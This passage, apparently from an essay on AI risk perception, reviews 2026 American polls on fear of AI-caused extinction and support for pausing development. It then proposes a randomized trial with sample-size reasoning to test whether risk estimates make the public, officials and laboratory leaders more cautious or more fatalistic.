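Incidents and tests therefore explain the costliest decisions better than any published probability. The probability could still matter, though, because a laboratory head who already thinks the risk is 10% may stop training after an alarming incident, while one who thinks it is 0.1% may fix the fault and carry on. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need records of what the leaders believed before July and which arguments they used when they decided to pause.

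### Fear and support in the autumn polls

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

Support fell when the proposed action was more drastic. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for Politico in which 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% opposed a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, largely because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many people evidently believed in the danger but also accepted part of the replacement argument.

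It is less clear that the September debate changed opinion. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September. If the two polls were about the same size, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But that question is about daily life, so people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

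None of these polls measured hopelessness directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He sounds fatalistic, but he may also be right that he has little influence. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, which many of them would probably not say if they thought control was impossible.

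The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to those who do not deserve it. Her worry is reasonable, but she offered no data to support it.

Pollsters could partly test this with answers they already have. In the Politico survey, 17% of Americans said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If these people supported a pause less than those who saw only a significant risk, that would be a sign of fatalism. The overall figures can't be used to check this, because the other 83% could account for all the support for a pause. About 350 people said destruction was almost certain, so Politico could estimate their support for a pause to within about five percentage points.

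### A trial that would measure caution

A better trial would begin by asking people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, on a stated definition and by a stated date, and whether they think anything could reduce the risk. Researchers would then randomly vary three things:

1. **The estimate.** Some people read a lower estimate, such as 1%, some read a higher one, such as 10%, and some read none.
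2. **Its form.** Half of those given the 10% estimate read only that number. The other half read that the risk is 3% with a named set of restrictions and 13% without them, with a 30% chance that governments adopt them. The matching figures for the 1% estimate would be 0.3% and 1.3%.
3. **The available action.** Half of each group also read about something they could do, why it might help and how to do it.

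These choices produce ten groups. The real estimates should come from forecasters who believe them, so that the researchers do not mislead anyone. All the messages should take about the same time to read, because differences in length made the results of the climate trial hard to interpret. People who see neither an estimate nor an action should read an unrelated message that takes about as long.

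The researchers could then pay every participant $20 and let them give any part of it to one of several organisations working on AI safety. Participants could keep the money without explaining why. Afterwards, the researchers would ask again about the risk and what could be done, and repeat the questions a month later.

Measuring both money and beliefs would let the researchers tell apart responses that look alike in an opinion poll:

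| Response | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Caution | People give more after reading the higher estimate |
| Alarm without caution | The higher estimate makes people more worried, but they give no more |
| Fatalism | The higher estimate makes people give less and doubt that any action would help |
| Risk compensation | People give less after reading a reassuring estimate than after reading none |

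The researchers should report each result separately for people who started with different beliefs, since Kerwin's model predicts that the same estimate can make some people more careful and others less careful.

Such a trial needs to be large. Suppose 20% of people give money after reading the lower estimate and 23% after reading the higher one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 3,000 people reading each estimate, which means 7,500 across all ten groups. If 17% of participants began almost certain of disaster, as in the Politico survey, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more among them. The researchers should therefore recruit extra people who start with very high estimates.

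A trial with members of the public would not show how ministers and laboratory heads respond. A government could brief half of its policy teams on the estimate a month before the other half, then compare how much time and money each half sets aside for AI safety during that month. The teams should make real budget decisions and not know about the comparison until it ends, because officials may say what they think their superiors want to hear.

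There are too few AI laboratories for a convincing trial of whole companies. Suppose researchers gave an estimate to six of the twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, and four of the six later delayed a model, compared with two of the others. Even if the estimate had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance more than half the time. Before showing laboratory leaders a new estimate, researchers could instead ask them to write down what they plan to spend on safety and what would make them delay a model. If the plan changed, the researchers could check whether the leaders cited the estimate, an incident, a competitor or public anger.
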